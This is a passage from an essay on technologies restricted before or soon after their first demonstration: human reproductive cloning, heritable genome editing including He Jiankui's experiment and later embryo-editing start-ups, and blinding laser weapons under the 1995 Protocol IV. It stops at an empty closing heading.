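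In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Costa Rica and the United States led a group that wanted to ban both. They argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, no one could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one, and that a ban on implantation alone would in practice require destroying embryos. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow research. Neither group would accept the other's treaty, and in November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

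In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters could read this as condemning all cloning, and opponents as condemning only the forms that offend dignity. Britain voted against it and continued to license research. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning would probably have attracted very wide support. Without one, people could still try to clone humans in countries that had no law against it.

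| Restriction | Date | Time from Dolly's announcement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British embryology Act | November 1990 | 6 years 4 months before | National law, disputed until 2003 |
| German Embryo Protection Act | December 1990 | 6 years 2 months before | Criminal law |
| US funding order | March 1997 | Within ten days | Condition of federal money |
| UNESCO declaration on the human genome, which rejects reproductive cloning | November 1997 | 9 months after | None |
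| Council of Europe protocol | January 1998 | 11 months after | Binds states that ratify it |
| British emergency Act | December 2001 | 4 years 9 months after | Criminal law |
| UN declaration | March 2005 | 8 years after | None |

### Why nobody has confirmed a cloned birth

Several people have claimed to have cloned a human, or to be close to it. Antinori and his colleague Panayiotis Zavos both reported cloned pregnancies but never a birth. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after the FDA intervened, and announced on 27 December 2002 that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before. By 2004 it claimed fourteen such children. A DNA comparison between a child and the person cloned would have settled the matter, but Clonaid refused independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* calls all such claims unfounded. By August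 2025 scientists had cloned at least 25 species, but Genetic Literacy Project's *A skeptical view of the still far-fetched idea of human cloning* (2025) still treated a human clone as a remote prospect.

Technical failure is enough to explain why nobody had cloned a human before 2013. Cloned human and monkey embryos stopped dividing after a few rounds. One reason, according to Vice's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, We're No Closer to Cloning Humans*, is that removing the nucleus from a primate egg also tends to remove or destroy proteins the egg needs to divide. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but he had faked the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before obtaining embryonic stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. In 2013 the group did the same with human embryos,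 partly by adding caffeine to the fluid that held the cells, and other laboratories soon repeated the result.

Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy, and Greely found no sign that anyone else had tried with such an embryo. In January 2018 Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China reported two healthy macaques cloned from fetal cells by Dolly's method, which had taken about eighty embryos and six pregnancies. Two more macaques, cloned from adult cells, died soon after birth. If human cloning worked about as well, a doctor would need a large supply of donated eggs and dozens of women willing to carry the embryos, and most of the women would miscarry or never become pregnant. This would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

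Opinions differ on how healthy the surviving children would be. Scientists warned in *Don't Clone Humans*, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, that at best a few per cent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth and that many of those died soon afterwards. Alan Colman, whose help Wilmut's team acknowledged in the Dolly paper, thought that people exaggerated the problem. He presented data showing that, in some groups, at least 95% of the cloned pigs, cows and sheep that reached birth were thriving. He told Science News, in *Dolly Was Lucky*, that his colleagues' abhorrence of human cloning biased their interpretation of the animal results. But his figures leave out the many fetuses that died in the womb, and a 5% rate of serious illness would be unacceptable in a fertility clinic.

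Few people seem to want a cloned child. Infertile couples can usually use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, so cloning offers them little except a genetic copy. Scientists also lost much of their reason to clone embryos in 2006 and 2007, when researchers learned to turn skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. More recently, people who want to alter human reproduction have had gene editing to work on. Even the market for cloned animals is small. One early pet-cloning company failed, although others survive by cloning dogs, livestock and polo ponies.

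Weak demand cannot fully explain the absence of human cloning, because an attempt would take only one determined customer and one willing doctor. Greely points out that bereaved parents, attention-seeking scientists and vain billionaires still exist, and that many countries have never banned cloning. He calls it "a real mystery" that nobody has even announced a plan since the technical obstacles were overcome. He suggests that China's three-year prison sentence for He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, may have frightened some imitators.

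The laws probably matter more than the number of countries that have them suggests. Cloning a primate takes years of practice and thousands of eggs, and the laboratories with that experience depend on public money, licences and the good opinion of other scientists. People willing to do without these, such as Clonaid and Antinori, lacked the skill. But the same laboratories might have avoided reproductive cloning even without a law, because so many pregnancies would fail and their colleagues would condemn them. Reproductive cloning has never been a safe procedure that large numbers of people wanted, so the survival of the bans is weak evidence that a ban on such a procedure would last.

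A different demand for cloning may be emerging among people who hope to extend their lives. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian company R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as spare human bodies (article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society). R3 Bio says it is developing monkey "organ sacks" to replace animal tests. It called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*. Greely told Wired, in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026), that bodies without brains might never work and that the "yuck factor" would be strong. If someone tried to grow a brainless human body in the United States with private money, the main federal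 obstacle would be the authority the FDA claimed in 1998.

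## Heritable genome editing was forbidden in many countries before He Jiankui did it

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, but in 2018 and 2019 two women in China gave birth to three children whose genomes He Jiankui had edited. Dozens of countries, including China, already had rules against heritable genome editing.

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. In somatic editing, doctors can edit a patient's cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children normally don't inherit the change. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or early embryos, and it becomes heritable when someone uses the edited cells or embryo to start a pregnancy. The child may then carry the change in every cell, including eggs or sperm, and can pass it on.

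Doctors already use somatic editing to treat patients. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease. But getting an editing tool into enough cells of the right organ is difficult and sometimes dangerous, whereas a one-cell embryo needs only an injection in a laboratory dish. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

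CRISPR, which researchers turned into a tool for cutting DNA in 2012, made heritable genome editing plausible. A short piece of RNA that matches the target guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to cut both strands of the DNA there. When the cell repairs the break, it often loses or adds a few letters, which can disable a gene, or it may copy a correct sequence supplied by the scientist. Earlier tools required a new protein for every target, but CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* describes CRISPR as much cheaper, more efficient and more accurate than older methods. Editing an embryo also takes far less skill than cloning, because a fertility clinic that can inject a sperm into an egg can inject CRISPR along with it.

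The method is still unreliable in embryos. Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and a faulty repair can delete a long stretch of DNA. Cas9 also tends to edit only some of an embryo's cells, which makes the embryo a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure that the remaining cells have the same DNA.

### Rules in force before November 2018

Some countries outlawed heritable editing long before CRISPR. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes cloning and altering the DNA of human germline cells crimes, each punishable by up to five years in prison. Under a 2008 amendment to Britain's embryology Act, anyone who places an embryo with edited DNA in a woman can go to prison for ten years.

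The main international rule is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention. It permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to modify the genome of any descendants. The convention lets states restrict some of its protections for public health or safety, but not this one. It leaves penalties to the states that ratify it, which must provide "appropriate sanctions" in their own law.

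*Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* reports that 29 states had ratified the convention by 2017. It also questions what "aim" means. A doctor who edits an embryo to spare one child a disease might foresee a change in that child's descendants without aiming at it. Germany and Britain did not join the convention and relied on their own laws. China and the United States were not parties either.

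China's rule dated from 2003, when two ministries issued ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cell research. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, read these guidelines as prohibiting clinical trials of heritable editing. But the guidelines set no criminal charge or sentence, and people who broke such administrative rules often faced only a warning or an official notice of criticism. Other countries also had bans. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human germline editing by law and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) only by guidelines. The survey classed nine others as ambiguous and the United States as restrictive.

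Two more restrictions followed the first reported use of CRISPR on human embryos, which Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published in April 2015. The team tried to edit a gene involved in beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder. The experiment was only a proxy for heritable editing, because the team chose embryos that could not have developed into babies. Many Western scientists condemned the work, but Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended it as basic research.

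That December the US and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit on human gene editing. In a non-binding statement, its organising committee supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed any clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In the meantime, the committee wrote, "modified cells should not be used to establish a pregnancy".

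In the same month the US Congress adopted the budget clause that stops the FDA from reviewing trials of heritable editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year. The clause itself sets no penalty, but a doctor who went ahead without the FDA's permission would break general drug law. Privately funded laboratories could still edit embryos they did not intend to implant.

| Rule | Date | What it forbade | Penalty | Time before He's announcement |
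|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Embryo Protection Act | December 1990 | Altering the DNA of human germline cells | Up to five years in prison | 27 years 11 months |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | April 1997 | Interventions that aim to change descendants' genomes | Left to each state | 21 years 7 months |
| Chinese ethical guidelines | 2003 | Clinical trials of heritable editing | No criminal penalty | About 15 years |
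| US budget clause | December 2015 | FDA review of trials | None of its own | 2 years 11 months |
| Summit statement | December 2015 | Pregnancies with edited cells | None | 2 years 11 months |

All five came before the full demonstration, and three also came before Huang's experiment. But biologists had been adding heritable genes to mice since the early 1980s, so even the German law came after a distant proxy demonstration.

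Scientific opinion softened a little after 2015. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict oversight. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review of position statements from around the world, found that few other groups took this view and that most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

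### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV by editing the gene CCR5, which codes for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. About 10% of the copies of this gene in people of European origin lack a particular stretch of 32 DNA letters, and this deletion disables the protein. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, people with two such copies are much more resistant to HIV, but strains that enter cells through another protein can still infect them.

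In 2017 He Jiankui began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Clinics could already reliably stop a father from passing on the virus, so the children did not need edited genes. But Chinese rules normally kept men with HIV from using IVF, which gave the couples a strong reason to join. He told the Associated Press that his team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts before achieving a twin pregnancy. The twins, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. A second woman gave birth to a third edited child, Amy, in 2019.

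None of the reported edits reproduced the natural 32-letter deletion. *Gene-edited babies* describes team data showing that Lulu had one normal copy of CCR5 and one that lacked 15 letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the shortened copy would still produce most of the protein, which might work. Lulu therefore probably gained little protection from HIV, if any. Both of Nana's copies had changed, but nobody had tested whether these changes would block it.

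There are also reasons to doubt the data. The samples from Nana's birth included placenta and umbilical cord but contained no trace of her mother's normal gene, which *Gene-edited babies* calls surprising. Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist who reviewed He's unpublished manuscript, saw signs that the embryos were mosaics. In January 2026 He described the results as three "healthy, beautiful babies", but nobody has independently evaluated the children, according to The New York Times (2026).

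A Chinese court later found that He and his two main collaborators had forged ethics documents and misled the doctors who implanted the embryos. He concealed risks from the parents and recruited other people to take their medical examinations. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development.

His university denied knowing about the experiment and pointed out that he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. Some scientists abroad did know. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April and replied that he disapproved, according to emails that the Associated Press obtained. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* says it is still unclear how much support He had from institutions and other scientists. No clear rule required foreign colleagues to report him, and there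 was no obvious international body to report him to.

He Jiankui planned to announce the births at the second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong. On 25 November 2018, two days before it opened, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding documents in China's public registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui posted five videos about the twins on YouTube the same day. The Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* at first praised "a historical breakthrough", but 122 Chinese scientists soon called the work crazy, and the authorities suspended his research on 29 November.

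### Prosecution and new rules

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. His collaborators Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou received shorter sentences and smaller fines. According to *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors*, the judges found that the three had knowingly broken Chinese regulations, but convicted them of practising medicine without a licence. He Jiankui was not a doctor. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to imprison a licensed fertility specialist who had edited the embryos with honest consent.

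China closed this gap in 2020. In May the legislature added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code, and in December it made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases. Ethical guidelines from July 2024 forbid any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible, but list conditions under which the government might consider it later. Zou and colleagues consider the guidelines friendlier in tone to research than earlier policies. They also complain that several Chinese agencies have overlapping responsibilities and none is clearly in charge.

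Scientists abroad disagreed about what to do next. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit called He's experiment irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and fifteen others responded in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement at home. Governments never adopted the proposal, though BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly backed it.

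The World Health Organization set up an expert committee in December 2018, and the committee published its governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. Its proposals included a confidential channel for reporting unsafe or illegal editing, which might have helped people who had heard about He's plans. WHO cannot punish anyone, so it depends on governments and research institutions to carry out the recommendations.

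A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant documents from 96 countries. Seventy prohibited heritable editing, five more prohibited it with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Policies on laboratory research were much less settled. Zou and colleagues report that eleven countries allowed researchers to edit embryos that they would not implant, nineteen prohibited it, and 56 had no clear policy. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so the total of 75 includes rules that a court could not enforce. The same survey in 2017 would have counted China among the countries that prohibited heritable editing.

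### Did the earlier rules fail?

He Jiankui's experiment is weak evidence that restricting a technology in advance does not work, because he worked under one of the weaker rules. There is no comparable case from Germany or Britain, where he would have risked years in prison. He meant to publish his results, so he cannot have expected to keep the experiment secret permanently. He seems to have expected approval, or at worst a mild punishment. A known prison term might have deterred him, or at least the embryologists whose help he needed.

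A stronger law would not have made the experiment easier to detect. Chinese rules required an ethics committee to approve such research, and He's team got around this with forged papers. The authorities apparently learned of the project from the press, after the twins were born. If He had neither entered the trial in a public registry nor wanted recognition, the experiment might have stayed secret much longer.

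Nobody has acknowledged making another edited baby since 2019, and others see this as evidence that the restrictions worked. The rules from before 2018 explain only part of the pause, because most of what would deter an imitator today, including He's prison sentence and China's new criminal offence, came later. Someone may also have done it secretly, since an edited child would look like any other.

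Scientists also had technical reasons to wait. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a gene defect that causes blindness, and the repair failed in about half of them. Some embryos lost the whole chromosome that carried the gene. Egli told The New York Times that the method had "absolutely catastrophic consequences".

The medical demand is small too. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have IVF and implant an embryo that did not inherit it. Editing offers more only when every embryo would be affected, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of nineteen genetic disorders, which estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. Parents who wanted taller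 or cleverer children would be a far larger market, but hundreds or thousands of genes influence those traits, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely change more than about five in one embryo.

The best evidence that rules can stop heritable editing is that some people who wanted to do it have not. The Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov has not gone ahead with his plan, which the health ministry said it would not approve. American entrepreneurs have lobbied to change the budget clause or looked for countries with looser laws, which they would probably not do if they thought they could ignore the clause. Regulators in Russia and the United States can refuse permission, whereas the Chinese guidelines of 2003 had no effective equivalent. Two or three cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that whether a rule can be enforced matters more than when it was made.

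### Companies enter the field

On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited the lack of evidence that it is safe, the small number of patients who need it, and the lack of ethical agreement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. Some of the signatories' members sell somatic treatments, so they also have a business reason to keep an embryo scandal away from their field. The three groups repeated the call that November in response to news about start-ups, and Smith and Hunt (2026) restated the case in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

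Those start-ups had become public only a few months after the first call. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, stopped work at the end of the year after a dispute between its founders. Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and promised to operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York by September.

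Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, says it is studying whether newer tools can safely correct serious genetic diseases. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises genes for height and intelligence. One of its founders has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

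The technology has since improved. Base editing, which David Liu's group at Harvard introduced in 2016, nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter instead of cutting both strands. In June 2026 Egli's group reported using it to change genes involved in cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin in human embryos, without the severe damage it had seen in 2020. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. *Nature* published the study that September. The study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions remained before any clinical use.

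Egli's experiment was legal because his group used private and foreign money and did not start a pregnancy. But Alexis Komor, a stem-cell researcher in San Diego, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that it may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics to limit embryo editing. Komor also thinks the work opens the way to enhancement. Egli disagrees, because he found toxic effects that only a medical need could justify. Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos for disease and for traits such as height and intelligence, will support the next stage of his research.

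In the United States, companies may not have to wait for Congress to change the law. Some states have passed "right to try" laws, meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has cited these laws as a way around the federal prohibition. The centre campaigns against heritable editing. No court has accepted Tie's argument. It would be simpler for Congress to leave the clause out of one year's budget, which would free the FDA to consider applications.

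## Blinding lasers were banned after they were built and before they were widely used

In October 1995 governments agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. By then the United States had built several prototypes, and a Chinese company was advertising such a weapon for sale. Unlike the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing, which applied to scientists and doctors, this agreement restricted the governments' own armies.

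Armies had used lasers for other purposes since the mid-1960s. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to a target, and a designator marks it for a guided bomb or missile. Both can injure eyes by accident. A blinding laser uses the same kind of beam, but a soldier aims it at someone's eyes.

### How a laser blinds

A laser beam spreads very little, so even a low-energy laser can do harm far away. When the beam enters an eye, the cornea and lens focus it onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The spot burns in a fraction of a second. Peters (1996) explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that this happens at wavelengths of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres, which pass easily through the front of the eye. Many rangefinders work at 1,064 nanometres, which is within this band but invisible. Ultraviolet and far-infrared beams mostly cause extremely painful injuries to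 the cornea instead.

The US Army's Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would have mounted on an M16 rifle, could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light and direct it into the eye. Someone looking through binoculars could be blinded at several kilometres.

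Doctors cannot repair a retina burned by a laser, because it is nerve tissue and does not grow back. Glasses do not help either. A victim may keep some sight at the edges but lose the central vision needed for reading. Goggles block only the wavelengths their makers expected, and a weapon can emit several at once. A laser that dazzles people without ever blinding them is also hard to build, because a beam that dazzles at one distance will do permanent damage closer in.

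### From "science-fiction" to a draft treaty

According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Government experts discussed such weapons at meetings in Switzerland between 1974 and 1976, and some thought that nobody was likely to develop them soon. But two American manufacturers received contracts in 1975 and 1976 to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters.

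In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal because they cause unnecessary suffering. A few states that were interested in the weapons opposed it. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most other states had not heard of the weapons and thought they were "science-fiction". The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

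The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) searched military journals and found signs that the programmes were real. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. One meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that blindness was better than death. The experts replied that ordinary weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, so many laser victims would otherwise have survived with their sight. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot the soldiers it had blinded.

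The experts disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal. US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that it was legal, and considered it more humane than the injuries caused by comparable weapons. But most participants in the last meeting, who included 37 government officials attending in a personal capacity, wanted a specific rule. They suggested adding it to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a separate protocol for each type of weapon.

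Governments agreed to review the convention because of public anger about landmines, not because they particularly wanted to reopen it for lasers. The agenda had room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. When government experts discussed a draft in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having any. But the review conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition could have blocked the protocol.

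### The sales offers and the American reversal

In spring 1995, the Chinese arms company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87, a portable "laser disturber", at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet advertised that it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Meanwhile, the US Army was preparing to buy the LCMS. Doswald-Beck writes that both developments seemed discouraging at first, but helped the campaign by convincing indifferent ministries that the weapons were real and would spread quickly.

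She was well placed to judge, but the offers came too late to explain most of the support for a ban. The 25 countries had already declared their support in January. Arkin counted 37 by the time negotiations opened in September, so the offers may have helped win over another dozen. They were probably less important in the United States, where the pressure had other sources.

Senator Patrick Leahy and two members of the House had been urging the government to support a ban since December 1994. Early in 1995 the American commander in Somalia, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, refused to let his troops dazzle people with experimental lasers. Marines instead frightened away people in a hostile crowd by shining a laser on their chests. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote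 to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July.

The Pentagon's decisions that autumn were hard to reconcile. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training units. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind unenhanced vision permanently and would support negotiations against them. This wording could have allowed the LCMS, which the Army described as a weapon against optical equipment. But on 5 October, while delegates were finishing the protocol in Vienna, Perry's deputy ordered the Army to cancel the LCMS.

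The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, known as Protocol IV, on 13 October 1995. China had expressed no opinion on a ban before the conference, but its delegate welcomed the result. The talks on landmines, the main purpose of the meeting, had broken down.

### What Protocol IV prohibits

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded delegates to add that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

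| Activity | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Prohibited, even if the weapon has other functions |
| Transferring such a weapon to another state or to an armed group | Prohibited |
| Researching, producing or storing such a weapon | Legal |
| Using a dazzler designed to impair sight only temporarily | Legal, with precautions |
| Using a rangefinder or designator | Legal, with precautions |
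| Blinding someone incidentally while using a lawful laser | Outside the prohibition |
| Aiming a laser at someone who is using binoculars | Disputed |

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Delegates agreed that the protocol should apply in civil wars, but left this out of the text because they had planned to copy the wording from the landmine protocol.

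The precautions come from Article 2, which obliges states to do whatever is feasible to avoid permanently blinding the naked eye with any laser, including by training their troops. Article 2 puts this duty on states, whereas an earlier draft would have prohibited soldiers from using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that under such a rule, a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers being blinded than about their being prosecuted.

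The protocol's most serious gap is its treatment of binoculars. Article 3 exempts incidental blinding, including by lasers used against optical equipment. A laser can disable an electronic sensor without harming anyone, but it passes through binoculars and burns the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding can't be called incidental. Arkin reads the protocol as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye. His reading fits the text better, because Article 1 covers only weapons designed to harm unenhanced vision. Peters agrees with Doswald-Beck but calls Article 3 a significant exemption.

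Blindness itself was hard to define. Article 4 defines it as a seriously disabling and irreversible loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that this scale measures blurred vision, such as cataracts cause, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number so that they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number too.

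Nearly three weeks after the conference, a US Army lawyer wrote that the delegates had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Leahy and his colleague Lane Evans protested that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the lawyer's interpretation and said his department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

### Was it a ban before demonstration?

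When the protocol took effect in 1998, the ICRC announced that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be "outlawed before being deployed on the battlefield" (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998)). Doswald-Beck makes much the same claim, but mentions in a footnote that British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s. Peters says more cautiously that the ban came before "widescale deployment".

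At least five American laser weapons existed as prototypes by 1995. The Army took two of them, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq War. American officials accused Soviet ships of aiming lasers at US aircraft in the late 1980s, although two experts doubted the account of one co-pilot's injury.

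The best evidence of battlefield injury comes from the Gulf War, in which military eye doctors recorded laser injuries to at least two American service members. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes one victim, a soldier who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly lost his sight. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding weapon. But an ordinary laser rangefinder can cause the same injury, so the wound does not show what kind of laser the Iraqis had or whether they meant to blind him.

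| Event | Date | Time before the protocol's adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US contracts for laser weapons | 1975–76 | About 20 years | Documented |
| British warships carry a dazzling laser | Early 1980s | More than 10 years | Documented, but its purpose was to dazzle |
| Eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq war | 1980–88 | 7 to 15 years | Intelligence judgement based on reports |
| Eye injuries in the Gulf War | 1991 | More than 4 years | Documented, but possibly from rangefinders |
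| Norinco advertises the ZM-87 | Spring 1995 | About 6 months | Documented |
| US production contract for the LCMS | 31 August 1995 | 6 weeks | Documented |

The protocol came long after the first prototype, but the prototypes were only proxy demonstrations. A full demonstration would be an attack in which a soldier permanently blinded an enemy with a laser designed for that purpose. No such attack before 1995 has been confirmed, so the protocol probably came before the full demonstration. This holds only if the reports from Iran and Iraq were mistaken or concerned other kinds of laser. The protocol clearly came before blinding lasers were in routine use.

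Accidents with ordinary lasers caused the same eye injuries that a blinding laser would, and doctors could describe them in detail, so the weapon's effects were known without a battlefield attack. The main uncertainty in 1986 was whether anyone would build the weapons in quantity, and the sales offers of 1995 largely resolved it.

### Compliance since 1995

Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, which brought it into force six months later, on 30 July 1998. The protocol had 109 parties by April 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It does not provide for inspections. Austria had proposed that states consult one another about suspected breaches, but the conference ran out of time to discuss the proposal.

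Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to diplomats who were discussing autonomous weapons, states that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", even by countries outside the protocol. Prototypes existed, so the claim about production is true only of mass production. Human Rights Watch also had a reason to present the ban as a success, because it wanted governments to prohibit autonomous weapons in the same way.

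People still aim other lasers at one another. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard vessel of blinding the crew of one of its ships with a laser in the South China Sea (Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023)). The incident took place in peacetime, and the ban would not cover a laser designed only to dazzle. That November, after a rise in incidents with laser pointers, the US Air Force planned to give its aircrews protective eyewear (Cohen's *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge* (2023)).

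Civilians cause many laser incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration had recorded 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft in 2026 by mid-September. Strikes were falling for the third year in a row, but the agency called the number "still too high" (Washenko (2026), in *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*). Armies also now use lasers to destroy equipment, which the protocol allows. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone in Texas that turned out to belong to the American border agency, according to lawmakers cited by Funk and Toropin (2026), in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*. None of these events is evidence that an army has fielded a weapon designed to blind people permanently.

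### Did the ban work, or was the weapon not worth having?

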